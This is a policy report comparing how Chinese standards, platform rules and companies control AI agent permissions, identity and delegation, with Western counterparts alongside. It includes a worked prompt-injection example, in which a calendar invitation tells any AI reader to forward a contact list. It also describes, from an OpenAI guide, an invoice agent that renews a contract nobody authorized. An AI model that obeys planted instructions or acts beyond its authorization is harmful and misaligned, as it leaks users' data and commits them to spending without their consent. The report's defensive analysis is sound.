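# Permission control for AI agents in China: standards, platform rules and company practice compared with the West

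## AI agents, permissions and the bodies that write China's rules

An AI agent (in Chinese 智能体, *zhinengti*) is software that carries out tasks for a user. It reads files and screens, calls other programs, places orders and sends messages, and it remembers earlier steps so that it can carry out many in sequence. A chatbot that runs on the same kind of language model answers with text and leaves the reader to decide what to do.

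Chinese officials make the same distinction. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions, China's first policy framework for agents. The Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated in Geopolitechs' commentary *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), which includes the full text in English. The Chinese vocabulary took a while to settle. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, separates terms containing 代理 (*daili*), which connotes acting on someone's behalf, from terms that stress autonomy, such as 智能体, "intelligent entity". The Opinions use 智能体, which leaves out the idea of representing somebody, although much of the rule-making concerns exactly that.

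### Why permissions come first

When an AI agent goes wrong, it may delete a folder or pay a stranger rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would, and how much harm it does depends largely on what it can access. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of AI services. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official attributed privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions. Zhao Zhiguo, former chief engineer of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), made a similar point at a security conference, according to 经济日报's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026). Zhao said agents have changed from passive question-and-answer tools into entities that act. Zhao also worried that checks based on who is logged in may stop working when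 software operates a system much as a person would.

Western security agencies start from the same concern. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with partner agencies, lists privilege risks first, before risks of design, behaviour, structure and accountability. The order alone proves little, but permissions have a practical advantage over the other items because an outsider can set and check them without understanding how the model reaches its decisions.

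Many Chinese experts go further, according to Geopolitechs. They think American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can impose compute quotas, credit ceilings, access limits and a shutdown switch. This is a reasonable argument for focusing on permissions. It gives less reason to relax about runaway agents, because it works only while the limits hold, and many American experts worry about agents that find a way around them. It also assumes that users keep permissions tight, which is doubtful because, as AIIA (2026), a Chinese AI industry alliance, warned, popular agents such as the open-source OpenClaw come with system-level rights to run commands, open files and control the browser.

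### One errand, five terms

Suppose a woman tells her phone's assistant, "Book me a car to the station for tomorrow's train, and let my sister know when I arrive." The agent has to find the train in her calendar, work out where she is, order the car in a ride-hailing app and message her sister.

A permission is a technical right to read data or perform an operation, granted by an operating system, app or service. Here the agent needs permission to read the calendar, get the phone's location, operate the ride-hailing app and send messages. A permission does not limit the purpose it is used for, so software that can read a calendar to find a train can also read it to build a profile of the calendar's owner.

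Authorization is the decision by a user, or by an app's owner, that an agent may use a permission for a particular purpose. The woman has authorized the agent to look up her train, but not to study her travel habits and recommend hotels, even though the same permission would let it do both. Whether the ride-hailing company also gets to decide is a separate question, and it is contested in China.

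Confirmation is even narrower. It means that a person approves one particular action just before the agent performs it. For example, the phone shows the car, the pick-up time and the fare, and the user taps yes.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs. For this errand, that means access to tomorrow's calendar entries and the sister's contact details, but not to the photo album or the other three hundred contacts. The access should end when the errand is done.

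Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a stranger sends the woman a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description for any AI system that reads it to forward the contact list to a certain address. The language model receives both her request and the invitation as text, and it cannot reliably tell which to obey. A chatbot fooled this way would write something odd, but the agent may send the list because it has permission to read contacts and send messages.

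Her general authorization does not help, because she did allow the agent to send messages. Least privilege helps a good deal, because an agent that can see only the sister's entry has no list to forward. Confirmation helps if she reads what the phone shows her and notices the strange address.

The same ideas appear in China under directly equivalent terms. In June 2026 the news site Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, published a safety guide for assistant-type agents with five levels of protection. According to *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026), the guide sets a safeguard for each stage of an agent's working cycle: defence against prompt injection (提示注入) when material comes in, a least-privilege boundary (最小权限边界) when the agent calls a tool, and isolation plus human review of high-risk operations when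 it acts.

### Who writes the rules

CAC has the widest reach. It drafts rules for AI services and issued the Implementation Opinions with MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. MIIT oversees the telecoms and device industries and plans their standards. In October 2026, its list of proposed standards included security requirements for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, and basic requirements for agent interfaces, according to DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026).

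TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes much of the technical text. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards and had over 80 more in progress, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. In spring 2026 the committee's data security working group, WG8, took up a proposal on how agents may process data, from collection to deletion.

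TC260 launched WG9, its working group on AI security, at a "Standards Week" in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. It started with 89 member organizations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm Business Innovation. At its first meeting, the group discussed eight proposals for new projects and five standards already in development. SESEC reads the foreign membership as a sign of growing international engagement. Membership lets those firms take part in the group and see drafts early, but the member list doesn't show how much they can change the drafts.

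Two research institutes do a large share of the drafting. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs TC260's secretariat and led the national documents on how agents connect to one another. CAICT works closer to industry. It wrote the safety guide with Xinhuanet, contributed to the alliance's OpenClaw guide and led the companies' pledge on agents in November 2026. Industry associations can also issue their own standards. The China Software Industry Association matters most here, but the Internet Society of China also published *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求*, on the capabilities that agents need in different settings, in December 2025.

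Companies that will have to follow the rules also help to write them. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on the safe use of AI, lists among its drafters state laboratories, two of the big state banks, Huawei, Xiaomi, Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Kuaishou and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Phone makers want their assistants to work across every app, while app owners want to control who operates their service. Both take part in the drafting, which helps to explain why Chinese texts on permissions are not always consistent with one another.

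### From law down to pledge

Chinese rules on agents come in documents of very unequal force. From strongest to weakest:

1. A law comes from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. China has no law specifically on agents, but general laws apply to them. The Personal Information Protection Law is the obvious example, since almost any useful agent handles personal data. New legislation may follow: the State Council, China's cabinet, called in its 2026 work plan for faster progress on AI law, as *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of Chinese policy news, notes.
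2. A departmental rule (部门规章) comes from a ministry or an agency such as CAC and binds those it covers. In April 2026 the authorities promulgated interim measures on AI services that interact in a human-like way. An agent that plays the companion would presumably fall under them; one that only orders cars probably would not.
3. A mandatory national standard (GB) sets technical requirements that products and services must by law meet. None on agents is in force yet, though the Standardization Administration approved a project for one in July 2026, as 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reported.
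4. A recommended national standard (GB/T) has the same official origin, but companies choose whether to follow it. GB/T 42884-2023, on managing the security of mobile apps over their life cycle, bears on agents because the software association builds on its definition of an app.
5. A guidance document (GB/Z) is more tentative, and suits technology that is still changing. The example is GB/Z 185-2026, the series on agent interconnection of June 2026, which covers identity codes, discovery, interaction and the calling of tools. Even its size is uncertain: 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, counts seven parts, while 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight and then lists the same seven subjects.
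6. A TC260 practice guide comes from the committee's secretariat, which uses the format to publicize standards and give practical advice. On 1 July 2026 it released one on deploying and using agents, for individuals as well as organizations, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from a trade group of American technology firms. Advice can travel, too. By August Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2026), had drawn on that guide for its own safety checklist.
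7. A group standard (团体标准) is a voluntary standard from an industry association. T/SIA 050-2025 and T/SIA 065-2025, both from the China Software Industry Association, belong here.
8. A self-discipline convention is a promise that companies make in public. In November 2026 CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Douyin and others, 20 initiators in all, launched one on agents with eight commitments. They include work against agents that exceed their authority or leak private data, as 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, described.

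Only the first three items on this list are binding in themselves. The rest, starting with the recommended standard, are voluntary unless a regulator, a court or a contract gives them force. Nearly all the detailed Chinese text on agents is in these voluntary documents. DigiChina calls such documents "soft law" because they guide businesses in a field where binding rules are still on the way. The general laws higher on the list are strict, but their drafters did not have agents in mind.

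### Three texts that recur

The Implementation Opinions are a policy document, in which the three issuing bodies tell the rest of government and industry what to work on, so they fall outside the ladder. They also support the "AI+" plan that the State Council (2025) released in August 2025, which targets over 70 per cent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. On permissions, they mainly divide decisions into three classes: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization and those that the agent may make alone. The issuers also want stricter controls where the risk is higher. Sensitive sectors face filing, testing and product recalls, while daily entertainment and office work rely mostly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A phone assistant that orders a car probably belongs nearer the lenient end, so the voluntary texts may matter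 more to ordinary users than their rank suggests.

The China Software Industry Association (中国软件行业协会) standard T/SIA 050-2025, *移动互联网服务可访问性安全要求* (Accessibility Security Requirements for Mobile Internet Services), took effect on 3 April 2025. It covers accessibility because many phone agents worked through the accessibility service (无障碍服务), an Android function for disabled users that can read the screen and simulate taps. The association says agents should follow the principle of least privilege and obtain "dual authorization" (双重授权), first from the third-party app and then from the user. It reserves the accessibility service for people who need special assistance.

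Six months later, on 10 October 2025, the same association issued T/SIA 065-2025 (中国软件行业协会, *智能体行为安全要求*, 2025), which covers the behaviour of agents that work with other companies' apps on phones, computers and wearables. It is built around user control. The user can start, stop or take over the agent at any time, and third-party apps should not demand extra authorization that gets in the way. One annex lists actions that an agent should not perform for the user, including payments, password changes and permanent deletion. A second lists sensitive actions that call for a visible reminder. On the station errand, ordering the car and writing to the sister would each need a reminder, and the woman would have to pay the fare herself.

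The two standards conflict on whether the app's owner must also agree. Beihang University, Beijing Jiaotong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation helped to draft both, which makes it less likely that the conflict reflects rival camps inside the association. The later text does not expressly withdraw the earlier one. Both standards are also narrower than the Opinions. T/SIA 050-2025 covers agents that operate apps through system permissions such as the accessibility service, and T/SIA 065-2025 covers agents that cooperate with third-party apps on a user's device. An agent that writes code on a company's server would count as an agent under the Opinions but fall outside both standards.

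### The Western side of the comparison

The nearest Western counterparts are of three kinds. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU pass binding laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on personal data and the AI Act on AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework, which has about the same legal force as a GB/T or a practice guide. The large AI developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide what their own agents may do and when they must stop and ask, and can change these rules with a software update without waiting for a committee's approval.

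Security agencies are also involved, through the Australian-led guidance. The law firm Reed Smith lists the partners as two American agencies and the agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Chinese drafters know the Western texts. When WG8 took up a proposed standard on protecting the personal information of AI users, SESEC described the proposal as aligned with the GDPR, the AI Act and NIST's framework.

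### Timeline, 2025 to 2026

- March 2025: The agent Manus, from a start-up in Wuhan, attracts worldwide attention. CAICT and more than 20 companies reportedly release a standard on agents for software engineering.
- 3 April 2025: The China Software Industry Association issues T/SIA 050-2025.
- 26 August 2025: The State Council publishes its "AI+" plan.
- 10 October 2025: The software association issues T/SIA 065-2025.
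- December 2025: Several large apps block ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant.
- 31 March to 3 April 2026: TC260 launches WG9.
- 30 April 2026: The US National Security Agency joins the release of the Australian-led guidance, as NSA (2026) announced.
- 8 May 2026: CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issue the Implementation Opinions.
- June 2026: Xinhuanet and CAICT publish their safety guide, and the standards authorities issue GB/Z 185-2026.
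- July 2026: TC260 releases its practice guide on deploying agents on 1 July. The Standardization Administration approves the mandatory-standard project. On 29 July TC260 puts out two more draft guides, on AI browsers and on interaction between agents, for comment until 12 August, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026).
- 14 September 2026: The government issues version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the subject of China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).
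- 4 November 2026: CAICT and the large technology companies launch their convention at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reported.
- By 4 December 2026: The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above CAC, has issued a new national informatization plan that calls for better assessment and filing of agents, according to 法治网's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026).

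## Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for

When a phone assistant orders a car, the ride-hailing company needs separate evidence to establish which software sent the order, which customer it is for, and whether that customer agreed to it.

Agent identity consists of a unique name or code for the software and a credential, usually a certificate or token, that supports the agent's claim to that name. Checking this claim is called authentication. The company normally establishes the user's identity separately, by having the user log in. Authorization concerns whether the user agreed.

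An assistant that obeys the hidden instruction in the calendar invitation and forwards the contact list will pass any identity check, because it is the real assistant, properly registered and working from the woman's real account, even though she never asked it to forward the list. Siemens' vice-president for cybersecurity made a similar point to 崔 in November 2026. A verified identity was only the first item on the Siemens list, followed by the purpose of the task, the limits on the agent's permissions, and who is responsible for supervising it and handling problems.

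The organization behind the agent matters too. Kech (2026) points out in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* that when an agent books a flight or transfers money for a company, the transaction looks ordinary from the outside. Kech has an interest in the matter, since he writes for GLEIF, a foundation that manages company identifiers. Still, an agent's identity code is of little use to a cheated customer unless it leads to somebody who can pay her back.

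### The national identity code

China's main text on agent identity is GB/Z 185-2026, the series on agent interconnection. It has seven parts, not eight, according to both the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) and SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*:

1. General architecture. This part divides the system into five domains: users, agents, identity services, services that help agents find and reach one another, and outside tools and resources.
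2. Identity code: how registration providers compose, assign and manage the codes.
3. Identity management: registration, accounts, credentials and authentication.
4. Agent description: how an agent's capabilities are declared, published and updated.
5. Agent discovery: how one agent finds another that can do what it needs.
6. Agent interaction, either one to one, in groups or in a mixture of both.
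7. Tool invocation: the steps and data formats for calling an outside tool.

Suppose a travel company wants its booking agent to join. The company applies to a registration provider, which verifies the agent, opens an account, assigns a code and issues credentials. Each code identifies one agent, and the provider can later suspend or revoke it. Before the booking agent deals with another agent, the two must authenticate each other. Access then depends on the credentials and the result of that check.

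*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, suggests what such a code might contain. It also uses an "agent identity code" and almost the same five domains, so the two designs are probably closely related. Its code may include the registration centre, the provider, serial numbers for the agent and for the running instance, and a check code. A company may run thousands of copies of one agent at once, and the instance number could help identify which copy placed a bad order.

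The scheme establishes who is connecting better than it establishes what the user wanted. MIIT's account bases access control on identity credentials and authentication, and includes no step in which the booking agent checks the user's actual instruction. The capability description covers only what an agent can do, so it doesn't show what this customer has allowed either.

Agents also change after registration. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told 崔 that agents learn, change and may call other agents, unlike traditional apps, whose functions are fairly fixed. Wu therefore wants checks beforehand, audits while the agent works and tracing afterwards. An agent that received its code from a provider in June may behave quite differently by September. The series provides for updates to a registration, but somebody has to notice that an update is due.

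### Drafters, pilots and legal force

CESI led the drafting. MIIT says more than 70 key enterprises took part, while 马 says over 30 organizations did, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and Inspur's business-software company. 严 (2026) reports in *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* that the drafters received more than 600 public comments and built a prototype to test the core functions.

Zhu Meina, a deputy director at the State Administration for Market Regulation, said at a press conference on 26 June 2026 that the series is only guidance so that it can accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error. But Zhu also said the authorities would make the identity-code standards mandatory when the time is right, and would speed up work on standards for auditing agents and for trade between them.

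The planned conversion matters most to foreign companies. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows Chinese standards, which would make having one a condition of market access. That timing is SESEC's estimate, and the standards authorities first want pilot organizations to test the identifiers and report back.

Those pilots began in December 2025 with a first batch of 27 organizations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University, China Telecom and Inspur. By late June 2026, more than 50 companies were running trials. 第一财经 (2026) reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* that in July the organizers issued the first identity codes, more than 2,000, to agents in key industries. 0dev's *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, a machine-written digest and so a weak source, also names Meituan, Didi and Lenovo among 18 backers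 of a pilot. If that is right, it matters because Meituan and Didi own the kind of app that phone agents most need access to.

State television described the goal as a unified identity framework for all AI agents, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Two thousand codes are a small start towards that goal. Ao Li, vice-president of CAICT, told 崔 in November that connections between agents of different companies and platforms were still undergoing technical validation.

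### Registration platforms

The Implementation Opinions propose to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" (translation by Geopolitechs). Such a platform would manage agents' digital identities, publish what each agent can do, and let users and other agents search for it. It would also hold information on each agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

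The word "explore" creates no duty to register. The proposed registration platform is also separate from the filing that the Opinions foresee for sensitive sectors, where regulators decide which uses to permit. The platform would work more like a company register combined with a phone book. A listing would help customers of an AI travel agent find out who built it, but would not mean that regulators had approved what the agent does.

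In October 2026, CAICT opened its "agent identifier and identity network" to outside organizations on a trial basis (李, 2026, *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*). The network works through centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere, and offers registration, identity checks, address look-up and discovery. It isn't clear whether CAICT's identifiers and the codes under GB/Z 185 belong to one system. If they don't, China will need a way for entries in one register to be recognized in another, or it will have within the country the same fragmentation that its standards bodies complain about.

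### TC260's draft guide on interaction

GB/Z 185 is mainly about getting agents to work together. TC260, the cybersecurity committee, addressed the security of those interactions in a draft practice guide it released for comment in July 2026. The draft is for companies that provide agent services, and it covers connections between agents and between an agent and an outside tool. According to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026), TC260 recommends safeguards for identity authentication, access control, secure communication, risk management, registration and discovery, and tool calls.

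TC260 names three risks. The first is identity spoofing, in which one agent pretends to be another, and authentication is the direct remedy. The second, unauthorized access, can happen even when every agent is genuine, so the guide covers access control separately. The third, "cascading hallucinations", occurs when one agent invents something and the next takes it as fact. If a travel-booking AI agent reports a train that does not exist, its valid credential may even make the error more convincing.

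Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, lists the guide as under processing since the consultation closed. TC260 does not appear to have issued a final version as of early December 2026.

### A train ticket through three parties

Suppose the woman tells her phone's agent to book her a seat to Hangzhou on Friday evening for no more than 400 yuan. Her agent passes the job to a travel platform's agent, which calls a payment tool. Each handover is a delegation, in which one party lets another act within the authority the first was given.

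A proposal by four Huawei engineers shows how the proof could travel along with the task. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration*, build on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that many websites use to let one service reach a customer's account at another. The customer doesn't hand over a password. She approves a request, and an authorization server issues a token, a digital pass that records what its holder may do. Song and colleagues illustrate their version with a health-advice service. For the train ticket it would run roughly like this:

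1. The woman logs in to her payment service, which establishes who she is, and approves the purchase.
2. Her agent contacts the payment service's authorization server. It must prove its own identity and show that its registration allows it to distribute tasks to other agents. The server then issues a token that names her agent as the applicant, the travel platform's agent as the one that will act, and the payment tool as the place that will accept the token.
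3. Her agent sends the task and the token to the travel platform's agent. Under GB/Z 185 the two would authenticate each other first. The travel agent also checks that the token is genuine and that it trusts the agent that applied for it.
4. The travel agent finds a seat and presents the token to the payment tool. The tool checks that the token is valid and that it pairs this agent with this tool. (Checks on the payer herself belong to the rules on payments.)
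5. Once the ticket has arrived, her agent asks the server to revoke the token, so that nobody can use it a second time.

An error can enter the chain before the first token is issued. A language model has to turn the woman's sentence into a formal request, and if it reads 400 yuan as 4,000 or picks the wrong Friday, every later proof will still be valid. Cryptography can show that the request came unaltered from her agent, but not that it matches what she asked for. Prompt injection can also change the request without invalidating the proofs.

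The price limit is also vulnerable because Song and colleagues define an agent's authority by resources, types of service, permitted operations and a maximum number of uses, but not by a maximum price. The payment service would have to write one into the token. Otherwise the travel agent might buy only one ticket, as agreed, but pay any price for it.

The Huawei engineers' proposal doesn't cover the choice of travel agent. An identity code can prove that an agent belongs to a company called Hangzhou Rail Tickets, but not that the company is honest or is the one the woman had in mind.

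Onward delegation is harder still. Suppose the travel platform's agent finds no seat and passes the job to a reseller's agent. The proposal's "static" version names every participating agent in the token in advance, so the payment tool should reject the reseller's agent, which is safe but inflexible. The "dynamic" version lets any agent use the token if it holds a task credential that the woman's agent has signed. Her agent can then bring in the reseller's agent halfway through the job, but anyone who stole the signing key could bring in agents too.

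Three agents that each have permission to make one purchase could together buy three tickets. Song and colleagues therefore offer an optional mode in which the server also issues a group token, which limits what the agents may do in total. This is probably the most useful idea in the proposal, because checking each agent separately would not show that together they had bought too many.

The most tempting shortcut is for the payment company, at the end of the chain, to accept any request from the travel platform's agent without checking what the woman approved, since it probably has a contract with the platform already. The agent would pass the identity check, and she would pay for whatever it had ordered.

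None of this is specific to China. At a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, Fayad (2026) argued in *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management* that existing identity models do not suit chains of delegation that cross platforms and organizations, such as one from a user's assistant through a purchasing agent to a supplier's agent. The Huawei proposal helps with such a chain only if all the companies in it accept tokens from the same server or trust one another's servers.

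### The American approach

NIST has so far mostly asked questions. On 5 February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on which it invited comments until 2 April. The centre wants to run a project showing how existing identity standards can work for software agents. It asked companies how they use agents, what problems agents raise that other software does not, and which standards and products they rely on. It also asked more detailed questions about identification, authorization, auditing, defences against prompt injection, and non-repudiation (ensuring that a party cannot later deny having taken an action).

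The concept paper accompanies NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. Through the initiative, NIST wants to promote industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, support open-source protocols that the developer community builds, and advance research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting. NIST promised research and guidance in the following months. Its publication page for the concept paper lists nothing later than the February draft.

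China therefore has the more complete text, but NIST has perhaps framed the problem better. NIST put identity and authorization into one project and also asked about prompt injection, so it covers the case of a genuine agent that does something its user never allowed. The practical plans also differ. The American centre works with commercially available technologies, and its announcement does not propose a national code or a central register. Under this approach, a company would presumably manage its agents much as it manages staff accounts now.

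Neither text is binding today, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect. An American bank might therefore adopt NIST's eventual advice because its supervisor asks about it, while a Chinese bank may one day be legally required to use the identity code.

### Are the two sides building compatible systems?

Chinese engineers are active in the standards work that compatible systems would come from. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols, has received the Huawei proposal on delegation and the one from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another Huawei-led draft, covers registration, discovery, access control and connections across domains, and was updated in October 2026. Two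 China Mobile engineers called for a digital identity that works across industries in *Digital Identity Management for AI Agent Communication Protocols* (Yao and Liu, 2025).

These drafts carry limited weight, because anyone can submit one to the IETF and the IETF has not endorsed them. A draft also lapses after six months unless it is renewed. Another Huawei draft, *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lapsed in May 2026. The technical choices are better evidence, and at that level Chinese engineers are using the same building blocks as everyone else. Song and colleagues extend OAuth and keep their version compatible with existing OAuth systems, and Liu and colleagues recommend TLS 1.3, the standard encryption protocol for web traffic.

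The ITU is less of a shared venue, because all four members supporting its work item on agent security are Chinese: China Mobile, MIIT, and the phone and equipment makers vivo and ZTE. The item, *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, is due in March 2027 and covers threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. A recommendation from this group might well be sound, but it would be little evidence of agreement between China and the West until others join.

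China's treatment of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the American developer Anthropic, is mixed. In July 2026 MIIT wrote that MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, had not produced a consensus and did not fully meet the industry's needs. GB/Z 185 introduces a domestic alternative, the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP), and its seventh part serves much the same purpose as MCP. However, DoNews reported that the ministry's October list included security requirements for MCP, which suggests that Chinese companies use the protocol or soon will.

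Huawei and Lenovo have also joined the Linux Foundation's industry association for agent standards, Huawei as a Gold Member. According to Geopolitechs, the association's work includes identity and authorization, and it plans to develop experimental protocols into global standards with the IETF and the web's standards body, W3C. Chinese and American companies are probably most likely to settle practical details there, since both have products that need to connect.

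China is also promoting its own series abroad. An English translation of GB/Z 185 came out at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, and Russian and Arabic versions are to follow. SESEC expects China to develop its protocols at home first and then propose them to international bodies. NIST is pursuing American leadership in those bodies, so although both governments want common standards, each would prefer to write them itself.

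The messages and tokens will probably be compatible, or at least translatable, but agreement on who may vouch for an agent looks much less likely. If the identity code becomes mandatory, a European travel company's agent might exchange readable messages with a phone assistant in Shanghai and still fail the identity check, because no Chinese registration provider has issued it a code. Liu and colleagues include a function that lets separate domains keep lists of the foreign domains they trust, though they leave discovery across domains optional. With such lists, a Chinese register could recognize agents from a European one if the authorities allowed it.

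## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

An agent with a valid identity can still empty a mailbox if it has permission to delete emails. Both Chinese and Western texts rely mainly on least privilege to prevent this. Companies can apply that rule at installation, for each task or at each tool call, and their choice strongly affects how well it protects them.

The user or an administrator can decide at installation which files, apps and tools the agent may use, and the list stays the same until somebody edits it. Access can also be limited to a task, so that an agent sorting a folder loses access to it when the task ends. Separate software can also check every tool call (a request from the agent to another program, such as "move this message") and allow or refuse it.

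A fixed list of permissions suits conventional software because its developers chose the steps in advance. A payroll program uses the staff database and the bank's interface in the same way every month, so an administrator can predict what it will do with them. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so an administrator who wants it to be useful has to allow everything it might need, even though on most days it needs only a small part of that.

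OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for companies, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits. Conventional software would stop because renewals are outside its rules, and an employee would recognize a new commitment and ask somebody. The agent may simply pay, since its permissions allow the payment even though nobody authorized it to sign a contract.

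A check at each call would not necessarily catch this either, because there is no reason to refuse a modest payment to an approved vendor unless the check also considers the task. Limits per task and checks per call therefore work best together. They take more effort than a fixed list, since somebody has to write the policies, and every check can delay the work. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work may push staff towards unsupervised tools.

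Written instructions telling the agent what to leave alone take much less work, but they can't enforce a limit. Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security training organization SANS call such instructions suggestions, as Pogorelec reported in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They recommend "default-deny", which means the system refuses anything not expressly allowed.

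### OpenClaw in China

The AI agent OpenClaw came out in November 2025, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Users give it jobs through chat apps, and it compiles research, drafts e-mails and coordinates schedules. In China, where people call it "the lobster", it connects to WeChat, DingTalk and Feishu. By spring 2026 the leading Chinese AI companies and cloud providers were offering one-click installation. Strangers on social media also charged to install it. A Chinese university's notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, compared hiring them to paying somebody to open your door and letting in a thief.

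The software combined system-level rights with weak default settings. It required a password on its network connection only if the owner turned that setting on, and it stored the keys to other services in plain text, according to *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS). Older versions also accepted connections from any network by default. The other university's notice cites monitoring data showing more than 340,000 installations worldwide open to the public internet.

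Official warnings came quickly. According to an April guide by the AI industry alliance AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟 (2026), MIIT's vulnerability platform published "six dos and six don'ts" on 11 March 2026, and the national notification centre for network security issued an alert on 13 March. AIIA had issued its own warning on 12 March. China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, warned that the combination of weak defaults and high permissions was a danger to sectors such as finance and energy, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), which relayed the advisory to Thai readers on 16 March.

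On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published fuller guidance for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, as Cui reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). Ordinary users should install OpenClaw on a separate device or in a virtual machine, never run it with administrator rights, and keep private data out of it, according to ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage*. This advice is sound, but it makes a personal assistant much less useful, because an agent that may not touch private data cannot answer its owner's e-mail.

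These documents were advice. A general ban on OpenClaw in banks and government bodies seems unlikely, because in April AIIA described pilots in finance, manufacturing and government, which ran on private servers with isolated networks and minimal permissions. Institutions could still set stricter rules. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, for instance, told people not to process bank details, passwords or classified research data in OpenClaw, but did not forbid the software.

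China's national vulnerability database CNNVD recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities between 14 and 28 April, some of them critical, according to the trade site AI Spectrum India. The number partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, and it doesn't measure how often attackers exploited them. But it supports the case for least privilege, because an attacker who takes over an agent gets whatever permissions the agent has. CNCERT and the national virus response centre also warned about counterfeit "skills" (add-on packages that give an agent new abilities) containing malware.

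### TC260's guidelines, stage by stage

TC260 also began with OpenClaw, releasing a draft on 31 March that covered only "OpenClaw-type" agents. Public comment was open until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). The final version of 1 July covers agents in general, so it will still apply when people switch to another product.

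TC260's practice guide is voluntary, although MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) summarizes its provisions as requirements. A company that ignores the guide may well break one of the laws it builds on. USITO lists these as the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the regulations on network data.

AIIA's April guide follows almost the same stages as TC260's, in more detail. Its drafters came from CAICT, Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The guide divides duties between providers, who supply or host the agent, and the people and companies that use it. Its checklist gives a fair idea of what each stage could mean in practice.

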